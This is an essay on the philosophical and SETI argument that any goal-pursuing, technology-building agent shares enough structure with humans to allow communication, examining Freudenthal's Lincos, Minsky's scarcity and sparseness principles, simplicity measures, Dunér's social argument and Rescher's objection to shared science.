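# Does Being an Agent Imply Enough Common Structure to Communicate with Radically Alien Minds?

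## The argument from agency to communication

The argument from agency to communication appears in the philosophy of mind and in the literature on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Its defenders hold that all beings that pursue goals, explore their surroundings and build technology will resemble each other in certain ways, whatever their bodies or histories, and that this resemblance would give two very different minds something to talk about. Critics doubt that pursuing goals requires any one kind of mind, and some also doubt that having the same kind of mind would enable two beings to understand each other.

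Suppose that a radio telescope picks up a signal a few hertz wide from the direction of a star 500 light-years away. It consists of four pulses, a burst of some more complicated kind, two pulses, a different burst, and six pulses. The astronomers know one thing about the sender, that it built a transmitter. They do not know whether it sees or hears, whether it lives in a society, or whether it is still there. Most people who look at the pattern will read it as "four plus two equals six". The argument from agency offers a reason for trusting that reading, in four steps:

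1. Whoever explores and builds has goals. A transmitter is the outcome of many coordinated operations, and something steered them towards it.
2. Whoever pursues goals in a world of limited resources has certain internal structure. With finite time, energy and memory, the builder needs some way of representing its situation and the effects of what it might do.
3. Agents with that structure in one universe share some concepts. They face the same physics and the same arithmetic, so some of what they represent will be the same.
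4. Shared concepts make communication possible. The two parties can start from what both already grasp and work up to the rest.

Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, makes the whole argument in a few lines. He writes that we need to consider only those aliens similar enough to ourselves to build radio or laser transmitters, and that their ways of thinking will match ours well enough for us to comprehend them. This argument relies heavily on the words "similar enough to ourselves". The signal establishes only that the sender could build a transmitter, and steps 2 and 3 have to settle how similar that makes the sender to us.

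### Lincos and the search for signals

The question took its modern form around 1960. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed looking for interstellar radio signals, and the astronomer Frank Drake soon carried out the first search, Project Ozma. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), most searches since then have looked for deliberate signals. The review itself covers any observable trace of technology, including those left by long-extinct civilisations, which could support step 1 even though there would be nobody to communicate with. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, points out that radio searches assume senders who want to announce themselves and do so in ways we can understand, and considers this highly unlikely.

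Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht, worked on the question of what to send. His book *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse* (1960) sets out an artificial language that a receiver could learn from radio signals alone. Latronico, in *Communication Against Logical Form*, describes the aim as developing the standard notation of mathematical logic into a proper language.

The pulses in the example above come from Freudenthal (1980), *Towards a Cosmic Language*, an article first published in 1958. Freudenthal labels the two bursts POF and RIK and warns against hastily adopting the obvious reading, in which POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". The same pulses also fit POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from", since four equals two subtracted from six. He proposes sending sentences with only one doubtful word each, such as four pulses, RIK, four pulses, and introducing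 POF once RIK is clear.

The sender next transmits equations such as 3+7=7+3 and 3+11=11+3, followed by 3+A=A+3, from which the receiver should conclude that A stands for any number. Pairs of formulas in which one always follows from the other introduce "implies". To introduce time, the sender transmits an unknown word DUR, a long dash, "equals", an unknown word SEC and a number, then repeats the sentence with dashes of other lengths until the receiver notices that the number is proportional to the length of the dash. Human behaviour is introduced through conversations between two characters, Ha and Hi. Ha asks Hi for the X that equals 2+2, Hi answers 4, and Ha responds with a new word. After many such exchanges, some with wrong answers, the receiver should be able to guess the words for "says to", "right" and "wrong". Space comes later. If Ha and Hi perceive the same event at different times,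 they are in different places, and the delay of a message between them gives the distance.

Freudenthal expected to need a volume of several hundred pages to teach about two hundred words of the language, not counting the purely mathematical and logical ones. Since each lesson uses words taught in earlier lessons, a receiver who misread RIK at the start would carry the mistake forward until some later sentence stopped making sense.

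Freudenthal's assumptions matter more to the argument from agency than the details of the course. He assumed that the receivers would resemble humans in their mental faculties and development, though not in bodily form. A history of the project, Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026), describes the task as the reverse of teaching mathematics to a child who already knows the teacher's language. Freudenthal's receivers already know the mathematics and have to learn the language. The same history traces the design to Freudenthal's mentor L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that words can prompt a hearer to construct a thought but cannot guarantee that it matches the speaker's. Lincos is therefore an attempt at step 4 that presupposes the other three steps. Even a flawlessly designed Lincos would not show whether a stranger has the concepts it relies on.

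### Agents, alien minds and stages of communication

An agent is something that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Part of the dispute is how much more the word implies, so it helps to distinguish two readings.

Thin agency is behaviour that reliably steers towards an outcome. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives a test for something like it. A system is minimally goal-directed if it pursues certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them, so that attributing those goals to it helps an observer predict its behaviour. Bacteria pass this test because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli, while a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't consistently pursue any state.

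Thick agency involves beliefs, desires and reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents a similar conception as the standard one in philosophy. On that conception, an agent is anything that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is typically acting for a reason. The sender of the pulses would be a thick agent if it wanted its neighbours to hear it, believed that a narrow signal would stand out against the background, and built the transmitter because of that desire and belief.

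Many kinds of system fall between the bacterium and the engineer. Dung distinguishes systems that merely learn which actions tend to have good results from systems that represent possible outcomes, how valuable each is and which actions lead to it, and that choose by comparing them. Step 2 concerns this range of systems. We can easily grant that a transmitter-builder has goals in the thin sense, and a thick agent represents its situation more or less by definition. But it takes a further argument to show that a system with thin goals is a thick agent, and that argument is missing if "goal" means the bacterium's sort at the start and the engineer's sort at the end.

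A radically alien mind does not share our ancestry, body, senses or culture, and might not share our concepts. An octopus does not qualify, because it is a distant relative that evolved on the same planet. The definition leaves open whether the mind shares our concepts, because ruling that out would settle step 3 without an argument.

Two minds have common structure when they share features of organisation or representation, whatever they are made of. Common ground is more demanding because it requires subject matter that both can represent and that each can tell the other represents. If the astronomers and the sender both have arithmetic, they have common structure, but arithmetic is common ground only when the astronomers can tell that the pulses are about numbers and the sender can tell that the astronomers have grasped this.

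"Communication" also covers several achievements. Detection is noticing a signal, here by picking the pulses out of the noise and recognising them as artificial. Decoding is recovering the signal's form, here groups of four, two and six, with two distinct bursts between them. People can sometimes do this with very little to go on. According to *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), an electronics engineer decoded a mock alien message composed by Drake after coming across it in a magazine for amateur code crackers. But the engineer and Drake lived on the same planet in the same century, which may have made the message easier to decode.

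Interpretation is finding out what the signal means, which in the example includes choosing between "plus" and "equals" for POF. A receiver can decode a message and still fail to interpret it. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) describes a blind society that easily decodes a message, finds that it is a picture, and can get nothing from it. Progress on interpretation has been slow even in theory. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) acknowledges that research into what signals mean has gone little beyond very basic statistical patterns. Exchange, the final stage, is answering so that the other party understands. A civilisation could read every word of a Lincos broadcast and never achieve exchange, for instance because the senders had died out.

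### "Must" and "possible"

Authors differ in how strongly they state the argument, and the same author sometimes varies within a page. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky writes that every intelligence "must" develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, shortly after calling his arguments "very weak".

The word "must" can describe what follows from the meaning of "agent". For example, an agent must favour some outcomes over others, because anything that didn't would not count as an agent. "Must" can also describe a physical or computational limit, as in "a transmitter must draw its energy from somewhere" or "a finite memory must leave something out". Or it can express only a confident expectation, as in "they must be home by now".

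"Possible" also has a weak and a strong sense. Communication is possible in principle if logic and the laws of nature don't rule it out, no matter how much time or how many examples it would take. It is possible in practice if the two parties could achieve it with the signals, equipment and lifetimes they have. The astronomers could in principle settle the meaning of RIK by asking, but at a distance of 500 light-years they would wait a thousand years for the answer. Lemarchand estimates that each exchange between stars would take hundreds or thousands of years.

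The choice matters for the claim that whoever builds a transmitter must be able to count. If counting is part of the meaning of "agent", the claim is safe from counterexamples, but it does not help the astronomers, who cannot tell from the transmitter alone whether their sender is an agent in that sense. If the claim concerns physical or computational limits, it covers every sender in the universe. Defending it then requires showing that no process could produce a working transmitter without representing numbers, and a single species that tuned its equipment by feel would refute it.

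Suppose instead that builders of transmitters very probably count. The odd exception does no harm now, but doubt accumulates along the chain. Give each of the four steps a probability of 0.8, assuming that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so a chain of individually good bets is more likely to break somewhere than to hold. (The figures are only for illustration; nobody has measured them.)

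The argument goes wrong if it defends a step as probable and then treats it as certain, so that "most builders will count" becomes "no agent could be beyond our understanding". *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* is more careful. It starts from the reasonable assumption that a civilisation able to signal between stars must understand basic science and mathematics, or at least have them somehow encoded in its messages, and concludes only that such a message "might" use a framework like ours. Someone impressed by Lincos could make a similar mistake, because even if patient strangers could learn the language in principle, the strangers who actually receive it may be unable to.

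### Where the main views part

Minsky accepts all four steps, provided the aliens are willing to cooperate, and attributes the common structure to scarce resources and the small number of simple ideas. Many SETI researchers rely mainly on step 3. Lemarchand reports their view that our science and an alien science should have the same basic principles, so that mathematics, physics and chemistry can serve as common ground. He adds that this assumes there is only one way to conceptualise the laws of nature. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, rejects step 3 for science. He argues that how natural science develops depends on the constitution and culture of the inquirers, and that we must presume we could not understand the science of remote aliens.

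Donald Davidson argues from language that we cannot make sense of a thought or language wholly closed to interpretation. This brings him close to the conclusion without relying on scarcity, and the necessity he claims is conceptual. David Roden resists step 2 because he doubts that any single account covers every possible agent. Other philosophers can grant steps 1 and 2, and even a modest version of step 3, while holding that some agents could think things that we cannot. They reject the assumption that what two minds share must extend to everything either of them can think. One can also accept the first three steps in full but reject step 4, arguing that sharing concepts is not enough for a receiver to know which one a signal expresses.

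## Scarce resources and simple ideas as a source of common structure

Minsky's 1985 paper makes the fullest direct case that minds with no common history will resemble each other, and it relies on two principles. The economics principle is that limits on space, time and materials force every intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. The sparseness principle is that minds searching among simple ideas will find the same few, including arithmetic. The economics principle supports step 2, from goals to internal structure. Step 3 also needs the sparseness principle, because two minds could both use symbols but for entirely different things.

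### Objects, causes and goals

A mind that builds a transmitter has limited materials, space and time. According to Minsky, the concept of a thing lets a mind manage space and the materials that fill it, and the concept of a goal lets it manage its time, including the time it spends thinking.

His argument for objects is that a creature could not learn if it remembered scenes only as wholes. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion, so the creature would never meet the same scene twice and could never apply what it had learned. To learn, it has to find groups of features that behave predictably from one scene to the next, and such a group is roughly what he means by an object. A cause is a feature that helps predict which actions will lead to a result. When too many features interact for anyone to pick out causes, the only remedy he sees is to describe the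 situation in parts, so that an action's effects stay mostly within one part.

Minsky imagines a critic asking why aliens shouldn't perceive whole scenes as a steady flow, without dividing them into things. He replies that a brain requires nourishment and makes an animal clumsier, and that dividing a scene lets the animal apply its whole brain to each part in turn. He compares holistic memory to a hologram, which stores no more information than other methods that use the same resources. A hologram makes it easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but hard to check whether a picture contains two smaller pictures that stand in some relation to each other.

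This is a good reply to someone who imagines a mind that never divides scenes, but it doesn't settle where the divisions fall. A creature that lived for ten thousand years, or that sensed its surroundings by taste, might group together features we keep apart, and its groups would serve it well as long as they recurred. The economics principle makes it likely that a builder represents some predictable parts of the world, but those might not be the parts we have words for.

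Minsky also looks for traces of this machinery in grammar. English speakers say that "it" will rain, although "it" doesn't refer to anything, and he takes this as a sign that our brains look for a cause behind every change. That is thin evidence, since Italian speakers say *piove*, with no subject. His point about clauses is better. A speaker can put one description inside another, as in "she knows that he heard the signal", which lets a mind treat a finished thought as part of a new one and use the same machinery on it again. He argues that aliens who couldn't do this would be unable to think about their own thoughts and would lack general intelligence, however good their other skills.

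Watumull and Chomsky (2020), in *Rethinking universality*, quote this passage and extend its argument. In 2000 Chomsky had written that there was no a priori reason to expect the properties of human language elsewhere, and that "Martian could be different". He and Watumull now suggest that it might not be so different, because the basic principles of grammar may follow from efficient computation in general and owe little to human biology. They make this conditional on the thesis that human language is close to an optimal design. Linguists can test that thesis only against human languages, and Watumull and Chomsky admit that how close the design comes to optimal is an empirical matter with many challenges outstanding.

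### Seven ingredients of fast problem-solving

By "intelligence" Minsky means the ability to solve hard problems, like those that a species must solve to build spaceships and long-distance communication systems. He lists seven ingredients that seem to him essential for solving such problems quickly:

- subgoals, to break hard problems into simpler ones;
- sub-objects, to describe things by their parts and relations;
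- cause-symbols, to explain how things change;
- memories, to accumulate experience of similar problems;
- economics, to allocate scarce resources;
- planning, to organise work before filling in the details;
- self-awareness, to look after the problem-solver's own welfare.

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, a theory of how to reach a goal by using subgoals to replace each difficulty with lesser ones. Minsky sees no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must work like this, so his argument relies on the lack of any other known idea as powerful.

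He includes speed to answer another of his critics, who points out that coral animals build on a larger scale than the pyramid builders did and asks whether we should expect to talk to them. He answers that evolution took about a trillion bird-years to arrive at flight, whereas people took only hundreds of person-years. An oriole's genes construct the brain machinery it uses to build its nest, and that machinery cannot take on a wide range of new problems. It would make sense to try to talk to an animal that learned to solve new, hard problems, but coral and orioles do not.

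The distinction is reasonable, but the astronomers cannot tell from the pulses how long the sender took to become able to produce them. Evolution on Earth has produced organs that emit light or deliver electric shocks. Given a few billion years, evolution elsewhere might produce an organ that emits a narrow radio signal, and the organism would need only thin agency. To apply Minsky's test, the astronomers would need evidence of speed, such as a signal whose design improved over a few decades.

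### The sparseness principle

Minsky's sparseness principle is that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things will tend to be identical. He pictures certain ideas as islands, because nothing near them does the same job except the same idea under another name or something vastly more complicated. Evolving minds find the same ideas because they try simple combinations first, as any other order of search would be hopelessly inefficient.

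His reason is that there are too few small sets of rules for most patterns to have one. We can make this exact by counting programs written in zeros and ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of 100 digits but fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs shorter than 80 digits, so fewer than one pattern in a million has a program that short.

However, simple ideas can be rare without being isolated from similar ones. Suppose a short program generates a pattern of a hundred binary digits. Adding an instruction to flip the 37th digit gives a program for a slightly different pattern. Specifying which digit to flip takes only about seven binary digits, and the rest of the instruction adds a fixed amount, so the new program can be only slightly longer than the old one. The counting argument alone therefore does not show that simple ideas are isolated. Minsky also supports this claim with an experiment on small machines and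 with the rigidity of arithmetic.

### The smallest machines

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With help from his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky set out to write down all possible tables, starting with the smallest, and see what each machine did.

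Of the first few thousand machines tested, some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. According to Minsky, the few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols by one. He calls these A-machines and regards them as the seeds of arithmetic. A machine that counted in some truly different way, a B-machine, would have to be so much more complicated that a growing mind would find many A-machines first.

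The search was small. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, dates it to around 1961 and reports that it covered all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. Each machine's table gives a response for four situations, one for each pairing of state and symbol. There are eight possible responses (two symbols to write, two directions and two next states), which gives 8⁴ tables. With three states there are 12⁶, or 2,985,984, and with four there are 16⁸, more than four billion. In his own survey, Wolfram found that only 12 of the 4,096 machines do anything but repeat themselves when they start on a blank tape. His machines have no halting state and those in the earlier search did, so the two surveys don't match exactly, but the interesting cases in the earlier search must have been few.

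Larger surveys partly support Minsky. Wolfram reports that all of the nearly three million machines with three states and two symbols settle into repetitive or nested patterns when started from a blank tape. But he also finds four-state machines whose behaviour looks random, and these were beyond the range that the two men searched. This doesn't refute the claim that counting comes early, but it means that their experiment covered only the part of the list where almost nothing else could happen.

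A more serious difficulty appears if we list a different kind of machine. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its neighbours. Some automata are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation if given the right starting row. Wolfram observes that someone who lists the simplest automata in order will meet a universal one within 110 rules, and probably within ten or twenty. He compares them with a universal Turing machine that has two states and five symbols, which is number 8,679,752,795,626 in its list. The gap may partly reflect which machines people have managed to analyse. Calude (2011) notes that a two-state, three-symbol machine has since turned out to be universal in a weaker sense, and there are only about three million of that size. Even so, a mind that worked like an automaton could come across general-purpose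 computation almost at once, while a mind that worked like a Turing machine was still going through machines that only erase their tape.

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram goes further and hypothesizes that almost any program whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can be as sophisticated as any other. He claims growing evidence for this. If he is right, there are many possible ideas to find beyond the very smallest machines, and two searchers could easily find different ones.

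Minsky also cites AM, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that discovered many principles of arithmetic during an evolutionary search. AM worked by altering small pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Lenat later explained in *EURISKO* that AM had done so well because standard ways of altering LISP code often turned one useful mathematical concept into another, which happened only because LISP and mathematics are so deeply related. When he applied the same alterations to heuristics (rules of thumb for making discoveries), the results were almost always useless. He made progress only after devising a new language in which small changes to a heuristic usually produced another meaningful one. AM found arithmetic quickly because it searched in a language that suited arithmetic, so its success is poor evidence about a mind that starts from a different language.

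### Bending arithmetic

As a schoolboy, Minsky tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. After days of making up multiplication tables, he had only systems that got arithmetic wrong or had no signs at all. He invites the reader to try leaving out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 has to be something else, say 5, which makes 5, 7 and 9 even numbers. Once the system is consistent again, the numbers have new names but the same properties as before.

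His other example is to let two different numbers be the same, say 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from both gives

0 = 6

and therefore

4 + 5 = 9 = 6 + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3.

The sum is now smaller than either number being added. A shepherd who put four sheep in a pen and then five more would write down three. One false equation about large numbers has made sums of small numbers wrong too, and Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary".

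The system Minsky has just constructed, known as arithmetic modulo 6, is a counterexample. It has only six numbers, and its whole addition table has 36 entries. Minsky allows that such systems have some use in abstract mathematics but considers them useless for keeping track of real things. He is right about sheep, but we track weekdays with arithmetic modulo 7 whenever we work out that ten days after a Monday is a Thursday.

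The collapse also depends on subtraction. A creature might add but never subtract, using a counter that runs normally up to 144, then returns to 139 and repeats the same six values forever. For this creature 139 and 145 are the same number, but 6 is not 0, 4 + 5 is still 9, and every sum below 139 agrees with ours. A simpler creature might count "one, two, three, many", so that four and five are the same and many plus one is many. Its system is consistent and needs very few resources, which should count in its favour in any argument from scarce resources.

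Anyone who needs exact totals of any size, and needs to subtract as well as add, will end up with our whole numbers, whatever they call them. Engineers who build radio transmitters probably have these needs, which would lead them to our arithmetic. But a mind with different needs could manage with something simpler.

### Simplicity depends on the language of the rules

The automata and the LISP code suggest that "simplest" has no meaning until we say in what language the rules are written. A theorem about description length makes the point precise. Let K_U(x) be the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that makes a machine U produce the pattern x. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

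|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof relies on the fact that a universal machine can imitate any other machine if the program begins by identifying which one to imitate. In Calude's example, all the machines are in a numbered list. To run a program written for machine number *i*, we feed the universal machine *i* zeros, then a one, then the program. This adds *i* + 1 digits. If V is number 1,000 in U's list, then every program for V needs 1,001 extra digits to run on U, however long the program is. The same reasoning with U and V swapped gives a second number of extra digits, and c is the larger of the two.

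The constant c matters little for long patterns. Two machines' measurements of the complexity of a billion-digit archive would differ by at most 1,001 digits. But the sparseness principle concerns the shortest descriptions, those of ideas that a young mind could stumble upon. It takes just 12 digits to pick out any of the 4,096 (2¹²) machines in Minsky and Bobrow's survey, so a constant of 1,001 could completely reorder that list.

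The theorem does yield a condition under which two minds must agree on which of two ideas is simpler. Suppose that idea A takes *a* digits to describe in our internal language and idea B takes *b*. In the aliens' language, A takes at most *a* + *c* digits and B at least *b* − *c*, where *c* is the number of digits needed to translate between the two languages. The aliens are certain to find A simpler only if *b* − *a* is greater than 2*c*. So when Minsky claims that the alternatives to arithmetic are vastly more complicated, "vastly" has to mean by more than 2*c* digits. Nobody knows *c*, and we would have to know the aliens' way of thinking to work it out.

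Graham (2022), in *Alien Truth*, thinks that other intelligent beings would probably use Occam's razor, but sharing our preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because they might still disagree with us about which of two theories is simpler. Attempts to find a neutral measure of simplicity have gone badly. Watumull and Chomsky recall that the philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected counting a system's basic terms, because purely mechanical tricks can reduce them to one. In the 1950s, the computer scientist John McCarthy hoped that the smallest universal Turing machine would reveal something about the nature of computation. McCarthy (2007) reports in *Simplest universal Turing machine* that researchers did find simpler machines, but the accompanying proofs and encodings became more elaborate.

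Someone who accepts the sparseness principle can reply that real minds do not run on arbitrary languages. A language that made arithmetic long-winded and something convoluted short would need a strange brain, and strange brains are hard to evolve. If every mind consists of parts that physics makes easy to assemble, translations between their languages may be short. This reply has some force because both sides share a physics. But Minsky presents the recurrence of arithmetic as a fact about computation alone, and this reply makes it also depend on what brains are made of. Turing machines and cellular automata are both easy to describe and build, yet different things are simplest in each.

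### How far Minsky takes the argument

Minsky claims less than his "must" suggests, and he asks the reader to pretend, for brevity, that things are clearer than they are. He also relies on the aliens being willing to cooperate, but neither principle gives them a reason to.

A third critic asks about aliens so advanced that we could not understand their concerns. Minsky grants that communication may then be infeasible. His arguments may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He hopes that even advanced minds would keep some way of accounting for space and time, which could serve as a universal currency. This concession is a problem for SETI because humans have had radio for little more than a century, so any civilisation we hear from has probably had it for much longer and may be past the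 stages his arguments cover.

He also limits the principle to simple ideas, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways and sparseness must fail for them. Besides arithmetic, he suggests utility, linear approximation and simple program-like processes as possible islands, which would perhaps be enough to arrange some trade. We can't tell by introspection which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us because complex machinery in the brain does the work, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

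Minsky also uses sparseness to explain why speakers can trust that they understand each other. If two people use the word "green" in the same way, they probably mean the same thing by it, because any other meaning that fit all the same uses would be far more complicated. This argument is weaker at the start of a conversation, because different readings can be about equally simple, as with Freudenthal's pulses, which can be read as "four plus two equals six" or "four equals two subtracted from six".

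### Builders who already communicate

Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, argues that developing a technology for interstellar communication requires cooperation as well as the ability to solve problems within limits of time, space and materials. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bomb, involved more than 130,000 people, and he doubts that a few brains could hold the knowledge that an advanced technology requires.

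People who work together on something that does not yet exist have to share a goal and attend to the same things. They also have to discuss absent objects and future needs, which requires symbols. All this depends on what Dunér calls intersubjectivity, the sharing of experiences about objects and events. In its developed form, it includes representing what others feel, attend to, want, intend and believe. If he is right, the beings who built the transmitter had long been communicating with each other.

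This common structure differs from Minsky's. Dunér does not expect aliens to think like us, and he agrees with Rescher that their science could have taken a very different path. He hopes instead to rely on joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. He proposes starting with signals that point to something both can observe, such as a periodic event in the sky, before sending abstract messages.

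His evidence comes from one planet. He notes that the more flexible species, such as primates, dolphins and crows, tend to be social, but octopuses are flexible and mostly solitary. Some of his inferences also go beyond the evidence. He expects a long-lasting advanced civilisation to be egalitarian, partly because orders would take too long to cross space, yet the Manhattan Project was a military hierarchy.

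Dunér himself considers one hard case, a solitary intelligence like the planet-wide ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. He thinks it unlikely, because flexible minds evolve only where there are distinct genetic units that vary. That is a reason to expect a population somewhere in the mind's past, but it does not show that its members cooperated or that they stayed separate. They might have merged, or one might have outlived the rest. A planet-sized mind could hold by itself the knowledge that we spread over 130,000 people, and could build a transmitter without wondering what someone else was thinking. It would still have finite materials and time, so the economics principle would apply to it even though the social argument did not.

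A colony without individual minds raises a similar problem. Suppose insects each responded only to what their neighbours had just built, and their combined work solved new engineering problems within a few years. The colony would be intelligent by Minsky's test of speed. Its members would exchange signals, but they would not need to understand each other's minds to do so, just as neurons in a brain do not. Dunér accepts that basic cooperation such as flocking takes little cognition and no communicative skill, but he holds that advanced technology requires the human kind of cooperation. The colony would be a counterexample. Nobody has observed such a colony, so the example shows only that the link between technology and intersubjectivity is not necessary.

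The social argument is stronger when it starts from a message. Dunér explains that a sender who communicates intends to produce a response and intends the receiver to recognise that intention. Even a solitary ocean would need some idea of another mind before it could address one. A transmitter alone is weaker evidence, because its builder might use it only as radar to track asteroids. The astronomers would therefore have to establish that the pulses are addressed to someone before inferring that the sender understands what it is to be understood.

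## Shared physics and mathematics as common ground

Minsky and Dunér look for common structure in what it takes to be a mind or a society. Many SETI researchers look to the universe instead. However strange the senders are, their planet orbits its star under the same gravity as ours, so their science should contain some of what ours contains. The astronomer Carl Sagan was a prominent defender of this reasoning, which Rescher (2003), in *Epistemology*, calls the "one world, one science" argument. Its premises are roughly these:

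1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. A civilisation that does science studies the nature that those laws govern.
3. Civilisations that study the same nature will discover some of the same laws.
4. Whatever two civilisations have both discovered gives them something to talk about.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, Whiteson points out that the second law of thermodynamics, which nineteenth-century scientists worked out with primitive engines and flasks of gas, also holds when black holes merge more than a billion light-years away. He credits Newton with the claim that our laws extend beyond Earth, and Sagan with the further claim that everyone must discover them. The evidence from black holes supports only Newton's claim, because a species can depend on physical laws without discovering them, as birds did with aerodynamics for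 over a hundred million years. Some physicists go further than Sagan, such as the string theorist Thomas van Riet, whom Whiteson quotes as having no doubt that aliens will discover string theory, which no experiment on Earth has yet confirmed.

Hamming (1998) gives an evolutionary argument for premise 3. The ancestors of any civilisation with radio had to survive gravity, inertia, heat and entropy at every stage, so that civilisation has faced the same physical problems as we have. But the same law can cause different problems for different creatures. When a bacterium stops swimming, it coasts for less than the width of an atom, so inertia is never a problem for it. The argument works better for a species that builds radio dishes, because it has to stop heavy things from falling over.

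### What a radio-builder has to know

Another version of the argument starts from technology. Lemarchand introduces it as a reply to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that two scientific traditions can differ so deeply that they share no standard for settling their disputes. Even the same word can mean different things in each, as "mass" does in Newton's mechanics and in Einstein's. Lemarchand suggests that this worry may be excessive for SETI, because we can work out much of what the senders know from what it takes to build their equipment. The computer scientist Michael Arbib, quoted at length in Swartz's *Beyond Experience* (2001), finds it hard to conceive of a technological civilisation that can't count, add and multiply, and he expects its scientists to recognise Newton's laws in a message.

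A simple transmitter shows how much the equipment tells us. When a builder connects a coil to a capacitor, which stores electric charge, current can swing back and forth between them at the frequency

f = 1/(2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. Doubling both halves the frequency. A builder who wants a particular frequency has to act in a way that agrees with this formula, but could do so with a shelf of coils and a good memory for which coil gives which result. The formula would describe the builder's practice without appearing anywhere in the builder's thoughts.

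Humans have made plenty of technology without understanding why it worked. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an extract from their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), mention the pyramids, swords that kept their edge, and bread and beer, which people in many places learned to make long before anyone had seen a microbe. They add that understanding why something works speeds up invention, and that lacking this understanding can be disastrous, as when doctors went from handling corpses to delivering babies without washing their hands. They conclude that advanced technology is more likely in a species that understands physical laws, though science might not be strictly necessary.

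A radio transmitter makes it likely that its sender does science, but a sender that could sense radio waves would need science less than humans did. Humans cannot sense them, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s to test a prediction of James Clerk Maxwell's theory. Yet in 1879 the inventor David Hughes had already picked up signals from a spark a few hundred yards away, using a telephone earpiece and a microphone of his own design, with no theory of radio waves to guide him. Bakers can improve bread without any theory because they can taste a better loaf the same day, and a species that could feel radio waves might improve its transmitters in the same way.

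### Beauty and ethics

Lemarchand extends the argument beyond physics. In 1996 he and Jon Lomberg proposed that senders and receivers might also share principles of beauty, such as symmetry. Lemarchand's main example is the golden section, which divides a line so that the shorter part *a* is to the longer part *b* as *b* is to the whole:

a/b = b/(a + b), which gives b = a(1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618a.

The ratio of successive Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) approaches the same value, and 34/21 is already 1.619. Lemarchand suggests opening a message with the first 13 Fibonacci numbers and continuing with 2,986,128 on-off signals. That total is 89 × 144 × 233, a product of three Fibonacci numbers, so the receivers could arrange the signals into a short film of 144 frames, each 89 by 233 dots.

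Anyone who can add can produce the Fibonacci numbers, so they may well be mathematical common ground. The case for a shared sense of beauty is much weaker. Lemarchand finds the golden section in sunflowers, spiral galaxies, the Parthenon and the nautilus shell, but the nautilus does not fit. A golden spiral grows almost sevenfold with each full turn, whereas a nautilus shell grows about threefold. Even if the ratio did appear throughout the universe, that would give aliens a reason to know about it, but not necessarily to like it.

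Lemarchand argues that a civilisation with advanced science and poor morals destroys itself, so any that lasts long enough to hold a conversation between stars must have learned to live in peace. He expects it to extend this goodwill to other worlds. But a society could also avoid destroying itself by obeying a ruthless government, and a solitary mind would have nobody to fight. Neither would have learned to care about strangers. Lemarchand's conclusion also creates a difficulty for the argument from shared science, because he thinks benevolent senders would tell young civilisations very little about science and technology, for fear of giving them the means to destroy themselves. They could still send arithmetic, but they might avoid much of the physics that was supposed to be common ground.

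### Rescher's objection

*If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Johnston, 2025) describes an equation in Whiteson and Warner's book that adds four terms to Frank Drake's estimate of the number of civilisations we could communicate with. The terms are whether a civilisation has science, whether we could communicate with it, whether its scientific questions would mean anything to us, and whether the answers would benefit our science. A radio signal is evidence that the sender has science, but it is much weaker evidence of which questions the sender asks, and Rescher's objection is about those questions.

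He counts an activity as science if it aims to explain, predict and control nature, whatever theories it produces. Requiring theories like ours would exclude even the early Greek philosophers, whose speculations look very little like modern physics. He argues that any science results from an interaction between nature and the inquirers, who contribute as much as nature does. A botanist, a painter, a chemist and a woodcarver can all study the same piece of driftwood and produce descriptions that have almost nothing in common.

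An alien science could therefore differ from ours in its mathematics, topics and concepts. Its arithmetic might compare quantities without numbering them. A society of porpoises might have a sophisticated theory of moving water but no theory of crystals, and creatures like moles might never think of optics. The deepest difference is in concepts. Ancient medicine explained illness by the balance of humours, or bodily fluids, whereas modern medicine often explains it by bacteria, a concept the ancient theory lacked. Rescher compares alien science to the human science of the distant future, whose questions we cannot even predict because they will arise from answers we don't yet have.

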